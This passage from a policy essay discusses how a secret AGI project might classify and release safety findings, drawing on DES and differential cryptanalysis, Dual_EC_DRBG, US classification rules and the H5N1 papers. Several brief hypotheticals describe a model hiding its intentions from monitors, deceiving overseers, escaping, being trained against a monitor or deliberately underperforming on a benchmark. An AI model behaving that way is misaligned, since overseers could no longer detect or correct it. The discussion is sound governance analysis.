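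Ren and colleagues provide some support for this view. They list plausible arguments for and against treating various topics as safety research, and find that such arguments poorly predict how tests of those topics correlate with capability. For example, some older tests use altered or unusually difficult text to fool a model, while newer ones use jailbreaks. The arguments for calling both kinds safety research are similar, but one of the older tests has an 81.5% correlation with capability, while all three jailbreak tests have negative correlations. A reviewer who reads only a paper's title and introduction could easily misclassify it.

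A release authority doesn't need to sort every finding as either safety or capability knowledge. One team can produce a training method that halves costs and a warning that a certain test is unreliable, and a reviewer can still see that the warning would advance capabilities less. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe improving the balance between safety and capability, which is a matter of degree. A reviewer can rank findings by that balance, release those at the top and spend more time on those in the middle. Ranking won't help where the safety lesson and the dangerous method are the same thing, as with differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking technique.

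People also disagree about who would benefit from a finding with both uses. Critics of open research on model internals argue that capability researchers will exploit a new insight first because they are more numerous and have easier problems. The counterargument is that one more way to make models stronger adds little if many already exist, while a single working alignment method could matter a lot. Each side could be right about different findings, so a reviewer needs to know which insights or methods the likely readers don't already have.

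Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend that safety researchers avoid spillover where they can. They argue that these researchers don't need to build stronger systems to study future dangers, because the rest of the field will build those systems anyway. This argument is weaker for a secret project with the largest models in the world, because its safety staff can't wait for outsiders to catch up.

A safety finding with no capability spillover may go unused. A rival may not bother with a fix that makes its models 10 points worse at following instructions, so the project may have to accept some benefit to the rival's capabilities to get it to use the fix.

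### A test with four questions

A reviewer could rank findings using the following questions. The scoring is a suggestion, and a project would need to test it on old cases and adjust it.

1. Does the finding raise general performance? The project trains the same model with and without it and compares the results on general tests. No gain scores 0, a small gain 1 and a large gain 2.
2. Does it save computing power or time? This includes researchers' time and the time needed to make a new model usable. The scores are again 0, 1 and 2.
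3. Do outsiders already know the part that helps capability? The reviewer multiplies the sum of the first two scores by 0 if they do, by ½ if they know some of it or will probably find it soon, and by 1 if they don't.
4. Can the project state the lesson without the method?

The first three questions produce a spillover score from 0 to 4. If the score is below 1, the project can release the whole finding unless it poses some other danger, such as helping with weapons. If the score is 1 or more and the answer to the fourth question is yes, the project should release only the lesson. If the answer is no, the project has to weigh the benefit of release against the weeks it would lose.

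The third question is about the capability part because a rival that already knows the whole finding would gain neither capability nor safety from its release. In the earlier break-even example, releasing a method that brought the rival forward by 12 weeks removed 4 points of catastrophe risk but added 6. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival already uses the training method but has not noticed that it prevents escape. The expected added risk falls to 3 points and the expected reduction stays at 4, so the project should release the method. If there is instead an even chance that the rival knows everything, the added risk falls to 3 points but the reduction falls to 2, so the project should keep the method secret.

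The table applies the test to five findings from this section, as if a secret project had made each one before anyone else published it. The scores are judgements and partly depend on hindsight.

| Finding | Performance | Savings | Known outside? | Spillover score | Lesson without method? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy gets worse as models become more capable | 0 | 0 | No (×1) | 0 | Yes | Release in full |
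| A published training technique also reduces sycophancy in a new model | 1 | 0 | Yes (×0) | 0 | Yes | Release in full |
| Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a word | 1 | 1 | No (×1) | 2 | Partly | Release a general description; hold the detailed analysis |
| Models can learn from people's comparisons of answers (2017) | 2 | 1 | No (×1) | 3 | No | Weigh the benefit against the weeks lost |
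| Software lets AI agents find alignment fixes by themselves | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | Partly or no (×½ or ×1) | ½ to 3 | Yes | Reviewers may disagree |

The second finding gets a 1 for performance as a precaution, because a small test could have missed a gain. This doesn't change the result, since outsiders already have the technique. Human feedback gets a no on the last question because a competent laboratory could work out most of the method from one sentence about it.

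Two careful reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the agent software. The first considers what the software has done so far, which is produce safety fixes. Instruction-following got worse each time, so she scores it 0 for performance. She scores it 1 for savings because it speeds up alignment research, then multiplies the sum by ½ because outsiders are building similar agents. The result is ½, and she releases the code.

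The second reviewer looks at what a rival could do with the software. He expects it to find capability improvements if someone gives it different tests, so he scores performance at 1. He scores savings at 2, because agents at $4 an hour could replace a lot of expensive research time. He thinks outsiders' agents are much less effective and multiplies the sum by 1, for a total of 3. He therefore publishes the fixes and the fact that agents found them, but keeps the code secret.

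The reviewers agree about the experiment but disagree about whether to count uses that nobody has tried. The project could settle part of this disagreement by checking whether the software improves the models' results on general tests. If it did, the second reviewer would be right about the danger, and the result would itself be a new capability finding that the project had to protect.

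## A case where the two could not be separated: differential cryptanalysis

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of finding a cipher's secret key by comparing how the cipher encrypts pairs of related messages. A team at IBM knew about it by 1974 and used it to strengthen the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. IBM published the cipher but kept the attack secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The finding fails the fourth question of the test above, whether a project can state the lesson without the method, because a competent reader could have learned how to carry out the attack from the reasons for the design.

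### Why IBM and the NSA kept quiet

IBM began the work after a bank asked it to protect cash machines. A thief who tapped an unprotected line could record the message authorising a payout and send it again. The National Bureau of Standards, which wanted one cipher for all unclassified government data, chose IBM's design with advice from the NSA.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explained the silence twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that talks with the NSA led to the conclusion that publishing the design criteria would reveal the attack. The attack worked against many ciphers, so revealing it would have weakened the American advantage over other countries in cryptography.

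Coppersmith doesn't say when the NSA learned of the attack. Steven Levy's history *Crypto* (2001) suggests the agency already knew about it when IBM's team found it independently. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), IBM explains that the NSA's tests of the cipher had produced sensitive information, which the agency asked it not to discuss publicly.

Two Israeli academics, Biham and Shamir, ended the secret by describing the attack in full in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990). In the preface to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), they report that Coppersmith then told them his team had known about the attack all along. He refused to say whether it was the strongest attack the team knew.

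### How the attack works

DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits, using a 56-bit key and 16 rounds of scrambling. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight substitution tables. Each table replaces six bits with four. The other steps only copy, shuffle and combine bits in regular ways, so the cipher's security depends heavily on the tables.

The mixing uses an operation called XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the six bits heading for the first table are 000001 in one message and 110101 in another. Their difference, found by XOR, is 110100. If the six key bits are 100011, the table receives 100010 and 010110. An attacker can't see those two values but knows their difference is still 110100, because the key flips the same bits in both.

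The table turns 100010 into 0001 and 010110 into 1100, so the output difference is 1101. A different key could have led to a different output difference. Each of the table's 64 possible inputs has one partner that differs from it by 110100. Biham and Shamir counted the output differences for all 64 and got these results.

| Output difference | Count out of 64 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 8 | 12.5% |
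| 0010 | 16 | 25% |
| 0011 | 6 | 9.4% |
| 0100 | 2 | 3.1% |
| 0111 | 12 | 18.8% |
| 1000 | 6 | 9.4% |
| 1101 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 1111 | 6 | 9.4% |
| The other eight | 0 | 0% |

If the table hid differences perfectly, each of the 16 output differences would occur four times. But an attacker who feeds in the difference 110100 can predict the output difference 0010 and be right a quarter of the time, without knowing any of the key.

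The same counts help to find the key. In the example, only eight inputs to the table produce the output difference 1101, so eight of the 64 possible six-bit keys fit. In decimal, these are 7, 17, 23, 29, 35, 37, 41 and 51. A second pair of messages, 100001 and 010101, has the same input difference but gives the output difference 0011. The keys that fit this pair are 0, 20, 23, 32, 35 and 52. Only 23 and 35 are on both lists, and the true key, 100011, is 35. A pair with another input difference can rule out 23.

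An attacker on the full cipher sees only the original messages and the final encrypted ones, so he assumes that the difference follows a likely path through the rounds and multiplies the probabilities along it. In the best path, a difference enters three neighbouring tables and all three outputs match, which happens with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. No difference enters the tables in the next round, so that round does not lower the probability, and the pattern can repeat. Six repetitions cover 13 rounds with a probability of about 1 in 160 trillion.

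*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) covers the other three rounds without lowering that probability. Its attack uses each message in several pairs, which reduces the data needed to 2<sup>47</sup> messages, about 140 trillion. This was the first published attack on the full cipher that took less work than trying every key. But the attacker has to choose all those messages, more than a million gigabytes of text, and get a machine holding the secret key to encrypt them, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

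### What the hardening achieved

The standard contained everything needed to build and use DES, including all eight tables. IBM withheld the rules it had used to choose them. Coppersmith lists eight rules for the tables and three for the shuffling step. One rule is that, for any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs may give the same output difference. The row above reaches that limit, since its 16 counts each of 8 pairs in both orders.

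Anyone who read that rule would know what to count. The designers had also identified the path through three neighbouring tables as their worst case and arranged the tables to make it as unlikely as they could. Biham and Shamir's attack used the same path.

Outsiders had worked out several of the rules from the published tables as early as 1976, but they did not know what the rules were for.

Biham and Shamir measured how much the hardening helped by altering DES and attacking the altered versions. Their basic attack needs 2<sup>57</sup> pairs of messages against the real cipher. Changing one well-chosen entry in one table cuts this to 2<sup>37</sup>, about a million times fewer. With random tables, about a million pairs are usually enough.

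Other ciphers of the period did much worse than DES, as the results in Biham and Shamir's book show.

| Cipher | Chosen messages needed | Practical result |
|---|---|---|
| DES, all 16 rounds | About 140 trillion | Out of reach |
| DES cut to 8 rounds | About 16,000 | Under two minutes on a personal computer |
| Khafre, 16 rounds | About 1,500 | About an hour on a personal computer |
| FEAL-8 | About 128 | Broken |
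| Lucifer, 8 rounds | 24 pairs | Broken |
| GDES | 6 | Under 0.2 seconds on a personal computer |

Lucifer was IBM's forerunner of DES. FEAL came from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and its designers had described it as better than DES in several respects. GDES was an attempt to make DES faster, and its designer claimed it was just as secure.

### Benefits and costs of the silence

DES protected its users from an attack they had never heard of. They did not need to know why the tables were good, so withholding the explanation did not harm them as long as they used the cipher as published.

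People who designed or used other ciphers suffered most of the harm. GDES applied the scrambling function of DES, with its original tables, to larger blocks. Its designer reused the hardened part without knowing what it protected against or what else that protection depended on.

The NSA may have counted weak foreign ciphers as a benefit, since it could have used the attack to break them. But the secrecy also left American ciphers vulnerable, including Ralph Merkle's Khafre. No public record shows how much traffic anyone read using the attack, so outsiders cannot tell whether the United States gained more than it lost.

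Secrecy also protected the rules from criticism. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui found another attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis, which needs about a tenth as much text and doesn't require the attacker to choose it. Coppersmith says one of the original rules gave some protection and a broader version would have given more, but as far as he remembers, the team never used it. Outsiders might have noticed the gap if they had seen the rules in 1977, though this is speculation.

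Once the attack was public, open discussion did expose a mistake. Several researchers proposed replacing the DES tables with ones in which every output difference was equally likely. Biham and Shamir showed that about 2<sup>30</sup> pairs would then break the cipher. These tables made it easier for a difference to disappear within a single table, which the attacker could exploit in round after round.

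The secrecy also caused suspicion. At a government workshop in September 1977, experts judged DES sound but complained that they could not assess it fully without the design criteria. Critics alleged that the NSA had weakened the tables to create a secret way in. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, though it had "indirectly assisted" with the structure of the tables. The committee published its conclusions but not the classified study behind them, so sceptics could not check them.

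Coppersmith wanted his paper to end the suspicion, but he had helped design the cipher and so was not neutral. Biham and Shamir's experiments are stronger evidence because the two had no stake in DES and found that most changes to it made it weaker. The experiments make it very unlikely that anyone had weakened the tables against this attack, though they can't rule out every possible trap door.

### The length of the key

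Critics also attacked the 56-bit key, which was unrelated to the secret about the tables. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key would be sufficient. The key length was public, so anyone could work out the cost of trying every key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two leading critics, estimated that a $20 million machine could do it in about a day, for about $5,000 per key.

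Other experts at the time thought such a machine would be much slower or take years to build. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a key in under three days. The critics were right about the key, but those who suspected the tables appear to have been wrong. Outsiders could use public facts to argue about the key from the start, but they could not settle the argument about the tables until the 1990s.

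### Two later standards

The NSA later contributed unexplained features to two other standards. One was a correction to the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA is secure only if nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, published SHA in 1993. In 1995 it issued a new version with one extra step, which shifted some of the data by one bit. NIST said the change corrected a security flaw but did not describe the flaw.

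Three years later, the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on the original version. It needed about 2<sup>61</sup> operations to find two matching files, compared with 2<sup>80</sup> by brute force, which made it roughly 500,000 times faster. The attack did not work on the corrected version, so users who had accepted the correction on trust had been right to do so. Other researchers later broke the corrected version too, producing two matching files in 2017.

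The other standard was Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST approved in 2006. Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. It produces its output from *s* × *Q* and its next secret number from *s* × *P*. The standard included values for *P* and *Q* but no explanation of where they came from.

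In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points might know a number *d* such that *P* = *d* × *Q*. Anyone who knew *d* could reconstruct *s* × *Q* from a small amount of output and multiply it by *d* to get *s* × *P*, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. Nobody else could feasibly calculate *d* from the points, so outsiders could show that a back door was possible but not that anyone knew *d*.

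In September 2013, news organisations reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had deliberately weakened encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. Some companies had already built it into their products, including Juniper Networks, which had used its own value of *Q* in its firewalls. In 2015 Juniper disclosed unauthorised changes to its code, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced that value with another. Someone else can therefore take over a back door designed for one government.

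The record of DES and SHA would have been a poor guide to Dual_EC_DRBG. A more useful clue was whether an honest explanation would have helped an enemy. Explaining the DES tables would have revealed a powerful attack, but an honest designer of Dual_EC_DRBG could have derived both of its points from a public source by a published procedure, and shown the working, without revealing anything useful.

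### How far the case carries over to AI

A classified AGI project could also release a hardened product without the explanation. If it discovered a trick that lets a model hide its intentions from every monitoring program in common use, it could build a resistant monitor and give it to other laboratories without describing the trick. Laboratories that installed the monitor would be safer, but any that kept their own would stay exposed, as FEAL's users did, and might not know it.

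The benefit would probably not last as long as it did with DES. Banks could run the same cipher for many years, whereas AI developers often replace or retrain their models, and a monitor built for one model may fail on the next. Developers who adapted the monitor themselves could accidentally remove the protection, because they would not know which features mattered. The project could issue a new version for each new model, but outsiders would then depend on the project indefinitely.

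Outsiders would also find the monitor harder to check than a DES table. A DES table has only 64 possible inputs, so anyone with a computer can work out how it treats every difference. Nobody can test a large AI model on every possible input, so if the monitor were such a model, the project could train it to ignore a secret signal, and other laboratories might never find out.

With DES, the dangerous knowledge was in the explanation, so the product was safe to release. An AI product may itself contain the dangerous part. A rival could train a model on a small set of examples, like the one that improved the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, without understanding why they worked. Releasing a product without its explanation therefore works better for monitors and tests than for training data or model weights. An adversary could still make some use of a monitor by training a model against it until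 the warnings stopped.

The project should also expect outsiders to discover the explanation sooner. IBM's secret lasted 16 years in a field with few academic researchers, and by the late 1980s several of them were close to discovering it. AI has far more researchers, including automated ones.

In the meantime, a project could publish the conditions for safe use without the reasons. For DES, the conditions might have been to keep the tables, their order, the block size and all 16 rounds. Publishing them would have warned the designer of GDES, though an alert reader might have started to wonder what was special about the tables.

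## Writing a classification guide that separates safety from capability

A reviewer could spend days applying the four questions to a single finding, but the staff of a classified AGI project would write thousands of emails, test reports and slides a week and have to decide on the spot which parts were secret. A classification guide settles most of these decisions in advance. US rules give the people who write the guide a test for the damage that disclosing information could do but no test for the damage that withholding it could do, and a safety finding can involve both.

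### How officials write a guide

The legal basis is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It appears to still be in force, since the detailed rules in *Title 32* of the Code of Federal Regulations were still based on it in August 2026.

Under the order, an original classification authority may classify information that the government owns, controls or has produced. The information must belong to one of eight categories, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Two categories would cover most of an AGI project's work: scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to it. The second covers both a test showing that a model deceives its overseers, which reveals a vulnerability, and a test showing that it can break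 into networks, which reveals a capability. The guide has to separate safety knowledge from capability knowledge because the categories can't.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires every classification guide to give its subject, the responsible authority, a contact for questions and the date of issue or last review. Each guide must also list precisely what information to protect, with the classification level of each item, any special handling, the reason for classification and the date or event that ends it.

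The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) explains how to choose the items. People writing a guide first find out what is already known outside the programme, including unpublished work in other countries. They then ask which details would have saved the programme time if it had known them from the start, and how much. The answer is a rough estimate of the weeks a rival would gain, which the break-even calculation above depends on.

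Each item gets a single level. The manual bans ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" and the phrase "at a minimum". If extra detail would raise an item's level, the guide's writers give the detailed version its own row. Under each secret row, they briefly explain why the information is valuable, what damage disclosure would do and how staff can discuss the subject in unclassified terms. The last explanation could become the core of a release policy, because the writers have to decide what outsiders may hear while deciding what to withhold.

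Staff don't need classification authority to apply the guide. The model guide in the U.S. Army's *AR 380-5 Appendix G Security Classification Guide Preparation* lets them cite the guide they are using as the basis for a marking. Suppose an alignment researcher writes a three-paragraph report. She warns in the first paragraph that a common monitoring program fails, explains in the second how to defeat it, and proposes a better test in the third. She looks up each subject and marks the second paragraph Secret and the others Unclassified, which makes the whole report Secret. If she moves the second paragraph to a separate annex, as the order recommends where practicable, people without a clearance could read the rest.

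An Unclassified marking doesn't make a document public. The Department of Defense requires a further review before releasing even declassified information. It also doesn't authorise the public release of classification guides, even unclassified ones, so outsiders usually can't read the rules they contain.

### What officials may not classify

The 2009 order bars officials from classifying information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. This would matter if, for example, a model escaped because someone had set up its test environment badly. But the prohibition depends on the official's motive. A report of the escape would also describe a vulnerability, and an official could cite that to keep the whole report secret. A guide can make this harder by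 listing the cause of an incident separately from the technical record, so that anyone who hides the cause has to break a written rule.

The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". This would probably keep little of an AGI project's research unclassified, because a government that had made AGI a national security programme would already have asserted the connection.

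Research at universities has stronger protection. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, leaves federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control, the agency has to classify the work, and it should consider doing so before it awards the grant. Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021) still used this definition after an update in May 2025.

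NSDD-189 would help outside scientists whom the AGI project paid, but it would not protect the project's own results from restriction, because the project would not ordinarily publish them. If a university had an unclassified grant to study deception in open models, the project could not demand a veto over the paper. To restrict it, the project would have to classify the work or find another statute that allowed it to do so. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on the directive, criticizes it for leaving the administration a loophole.

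None of these rules requires officials to weigh the benefits of release when they first classify something. A National Academies panel on secrecy in the Energy Department recommended classifying a subject only if the benefits of secrecy clearly outweighed the drawbacks. An AGI project could adopt that rule without a new law, because the 2009 order permits but does not require officials to classify information.

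### Restricted Data

Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret from its creation, so nobody has to identify any damage first. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information.

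The category also applies to people who have never worked for the government. In 1979, officials persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

Congress could create a similar category for AGI. Officials would no longer have to decide whether to classify each new training method, but the category would also cover safety findings that used the same methods. A university researcher who independently discovered such a method might need permission to publish it. The nuclear law requires the government to review Restricted Data continuously for information it can release, and an AGI law would need at least the same requirement.

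### How the Tolman committee sorted the bomb's secrets

After the war, the Manhattan Project had to separate useful science from weapons knowledge. Its first attempt was the Smyth Report, the official account of the bomb's development, which the army published in August 1945. Reviewers asked whether a fact would help readers understand the project or help scientists in their work, and whether competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it once they knew the bomb worked. They also asked whether 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

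In early November 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the physicist Richard Tolman to draft a policy for releasing the project's remaining secrets. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* records that Tolman assembled a committee of seven scientists, including himself and Robert Oppenheimer. They first met on 13 November and reported four days later.

The committee considered the country's general welfare as well as its security. It doubted that hiding science could make the country safer in the long run. It thought close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but expected that control to weaken the United States badly after about twenty years. It sorted subjects into those the government could release at once, those it could release later and those it should keep secret. One criterion for release was whether people outside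 the project already knew most of the information.

*Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, describes the declassification procedure. Laboratory directors would pick documents and send them to a reviewer who knew the subject. The reviewer would recommend a decision, and the project's declassification office would act on it after checking the document against the committee's list and the army's patent rules. The committee wrote follow-up reports in February and June 1946 after consulting the project's main contractors.

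The list was also useful in diplomacy. In *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Oppenheimer used a December 1945 report on disclosure, apparently the committee's, to explain what information an international authority would need. But the public could not read the committee's criteria until the 1970s, when the government declassified the reports, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*.

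Alignment methods would be harder to sort by subject than the bomb project's physics, much of which was useful without being a weapon design. The test with 15 scientists would be easier to adapt. An AGI project could give a finding's subject to AI agents that had seen only public material, and check whether they rediscovered the method. Five agents working for 48 hours each would cost about $960 at the $4 an hour in Chen and colleagues' study. If the agents succeeded, keeping the method secret would probably gain little time. Failure would be weaker evidence, because human experts might still rediscover it.

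### The classified benchmark of 2026

The United States already keeps one kind of AI evaluation secret. *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

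Participation is voluntary. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order doesn't require them to publish anything.

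The order gives no reason for the secrecy. One possible reason, from *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), is that adversaries who saw the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer who saw the questions could also train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold.

Hickok still thinks the order keeps too much secret. Smaller companies and independent researchers can't learn where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. She also objects that there is no unclassified report to Congress, no role for the government's auditors and no way to obtain the criteria or results through a freedom of information request. An article in the National Law Review also predicts that many questions will not be answered publicly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced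 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order itself doesn't define a covered frontier model, and that the government's store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

These criticisms are reasons not to treat the test questions, the threshold and the results as one secret, but they don't justify making the questions public. A guide could keep the questions Secret, describe the threshold in general terms and publish the names of covered models. Hospitals and banks would then know when to expect stronger attacks. Naming a model would tell rivals that it was good at hacking, but its developer might already have advertised that.

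### A sample guide

The example guide in the table applies these rules to an AGI project. A real guide would also list the responsible officials, the legal category for each secret item, and when the secrecy ends.

| Row | Item | Level | Reason | Releasable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights of any model the project trains | Top Secret | Whoever holds them can run the model | None |
| 2 | A training method that gives the same performance with less computing power | Top Secret | It would bring a rival forward | None until outsiders publish the method |
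| 3 | The fact that a model can deceive every monitoring program in common use | Unclassified | Other laboratories need to know that their monitors may fail | The statement itself |
| 4 | How the model does this | Secret | Other models could learn the trick | Row 3, with a monitor that resists the trick |
| 5 | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Secret | They show how far ahead the project is | "Above" or "below" a public threshold, after six months |
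| 6 | How sycophancy changes as models grow | Unclassified | No official could describe any damage | The trend, without exact model sizes |
| 7 | The cause of an incident and its remedy in general terms | Unclassified | Others can prevent the same accident | A short description |
| 8 | The full record of an incident, with prompts and code | Secret | It shows what the model can do and how the project trained it | Row 7 |
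| 9 | The number of chips in a training run, with its start and end dates | Secret | Together, these reveal the total computing power | Any one of the three facts |
| 10 | The project's judgement of how hard alignment is | Unclassified | Others would have to set policy without it | A dated statement, with reasons from the unclassified rows |

The release authority could approve the forms in the last column in advance, leaving only unusual cases for individual review.

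Rows 3 and 4 separate the existence of a result from the method behind it. Publishing row 3 still risks helping a rival, who would know that there was a trick to find. The reviewers of the Smyth Report faced the same problem when they asked what scientists could deduce from the bomb's success. If many laboratories relied on the vulnerable monitors, the project might accept this risk and delay the warning until it had a resistant monitor to release with it.

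Row 9 is an example of classification by compilation, in which harmless facts reveal something secret when put together. Suppose a project has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second. Someone who knows only the number of chips can't tell a one-week test from a six-month training run. If the dates show the run lasted 100 days, the total is about 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which a rival could compare with its own runs. The 2009 order allows this kind of classification only if the combination reveals something that the separate facts don't.

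This row is also the hardest to apply. The press office might mention the number of chips while a scientist gives the dates at a conference, and neither disclosure alone would break the rule. The project would need a single record of everything it had released, which staff could check before releasing another fact.

### How guides fail

A badly written guide might contain the row "Details of model behaviour that could indicate capability: Secret at a minimum", which describes almost every safety finding. The Department of Defense manual warns that vague entries leave staff to rely on their own interpretations, and that staff may then protect too much or too little. But one of the manual's own examples protects intelligence methods that go beyond those used in universities and industry. If an AGI project copied this rule, it would withhold a safety finding because outsiders had nothing as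 good.

Cautious staff can over-mark documents even when the guide is clear. An employee who marks a secret paragraph Unclassified may lose their clearance, while one who makes the opposite mistake will probably hear nothing about it. Over-marking can then spread, because anyone who reuses the paragraph must keep its marking. If each paragraph has a 5% chance of being over-marked, a ten-paragraph report has about a 40% chance of containing at least one over-marked paragraph.

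There appears to be no official government-wide rate of over-classification. The best-known official estimate came from Carol Haave, a deputy undersecretary of defence, who told Congress in 2004 that about half of classified information might be over-classified. This was her judgement rather than a count. The Reducing Over-Classification Act became law in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

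Official counts show how widely an error in one row of the guide could be repeated. For the 2016 financial year, agencies reported about 39,000 original classification decisions and 55 million derivative ones, in which staff applied existing decisions to new material. That is about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one. The Moynihan Commission, which studied US government secrecy in the 1990s, called for more attention to the initial decision whether to classify, partly to reduce the work of declassification later.

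An AGI guide would also go out of date quickly. The Code of Federal Regulations requires agencies to review their guides at least every five years. Suppose a guide protects findings about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the computing power needed for a given result falls to a third each year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, three years later a model trained with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations could be as capable as a model at the threshold was when the guide was written. The guide would leave findings about the newer model unprotected, while still protecting findings about older models that no longer gave anyone an advantage.

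A project could instead review the guide every quarter and let each secret row lapse after a year unless an official renewed it. The Department of Defense already lets officials make urgent changes by memorandum, but they must add those changes to the guide within a year. A row could also lapse when an outsider independently published the same method. But if the project released its own version a week later, readers would learn that it had already known the method. Announcing changes in quarterly batches would make the timing less revealing, though other laboratories might wait up to three months for a safety finding that no longer needed protection.

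## Choosing who decides what may be released

Even a classification guide that officials update every quarter leaves hard cases, such as the agent software that two careful reviewers disagreed about. The release authority has to settle them. That authority could be project leaders, an intelligence agency, a board of scientists and security officials, a body outside the project or a legislature. Each knows different things and would be blamed for different mistakes, but past cases in biology, computer security and cryptography suggest that the rules the authority follows matter at least as much as who decides.

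### Five candidates

A release authority can wrongly release a finding or wrongly withhold one, and the first error is much easier to see. If a rival uses a published method, investigators can trace the approval to a named official. If a rival's system escapes because its developers lacked a method the project kept secret, outsiders may never learn that the method existed. Officials therefore have the same motive to withhold findings as staff have to over-mark documents.

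The table applies this reasoning to each candidate. Its entries are judgements about incentives, not measurements.

| Candidate | What it knows best | What people would blame it for | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project leadership | The findings, including those nobody has proposed for release | Losing the lead, or running an unsafe project | Withholds embarrassing findings and releases flattering ones |
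| Intelligence agency | What rivals know and want | Helping an adversary | Withholds too much |
| Mixed board | Some science and some intelligence, but only the cases it receives | Little, since members share responsibility | Decides slowly or splits |
| Outside body | What other scientists already know and could use | Suppressing science | Releases too much if it can't see the evidence of harm |
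| Legislature | What the executive reports | Scandals that voters hear about | Ignores routine cases and reacts late |

Project leaders have the most serious conflict of interest, because a finding that alignment is hard could persuade the government to stop their project. An intelligence agency can have one too. The NSA's director already decides which commercial models count as covered frontier models. But when the agency stayed silent about differential cryptanalysis, weak foreign ciphers remained in use, and the agency could have gained from them.

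An outside body needs security clearances, such as those held by the academic advisers in the group JASON, to judge the harm from a release. A legislature can't review findings one by one, but it can check how others review them. In December 1980, for example, the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) reported on secrecy orders for inventions and on government control of cryptography research. Its report came two years after officials had lifted the orders that caused most of the protest.

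### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both.

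In December the board recommended publishing the papers without the details that would let someone else make the viruses. Readers would still learn that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which scientists had not known for certain.

The board reversed its advice on 30 March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives its reasons and reports that members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific revision.

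The evidence had changed in the meantime. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization meeting in February, then rewrote their papers. The board also heard new information about the virus in the wild and received a classified security briefing.

The board's test favoured publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. The majority thought neither paper posed such a risk, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. If the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information, other countries might cooperate less.

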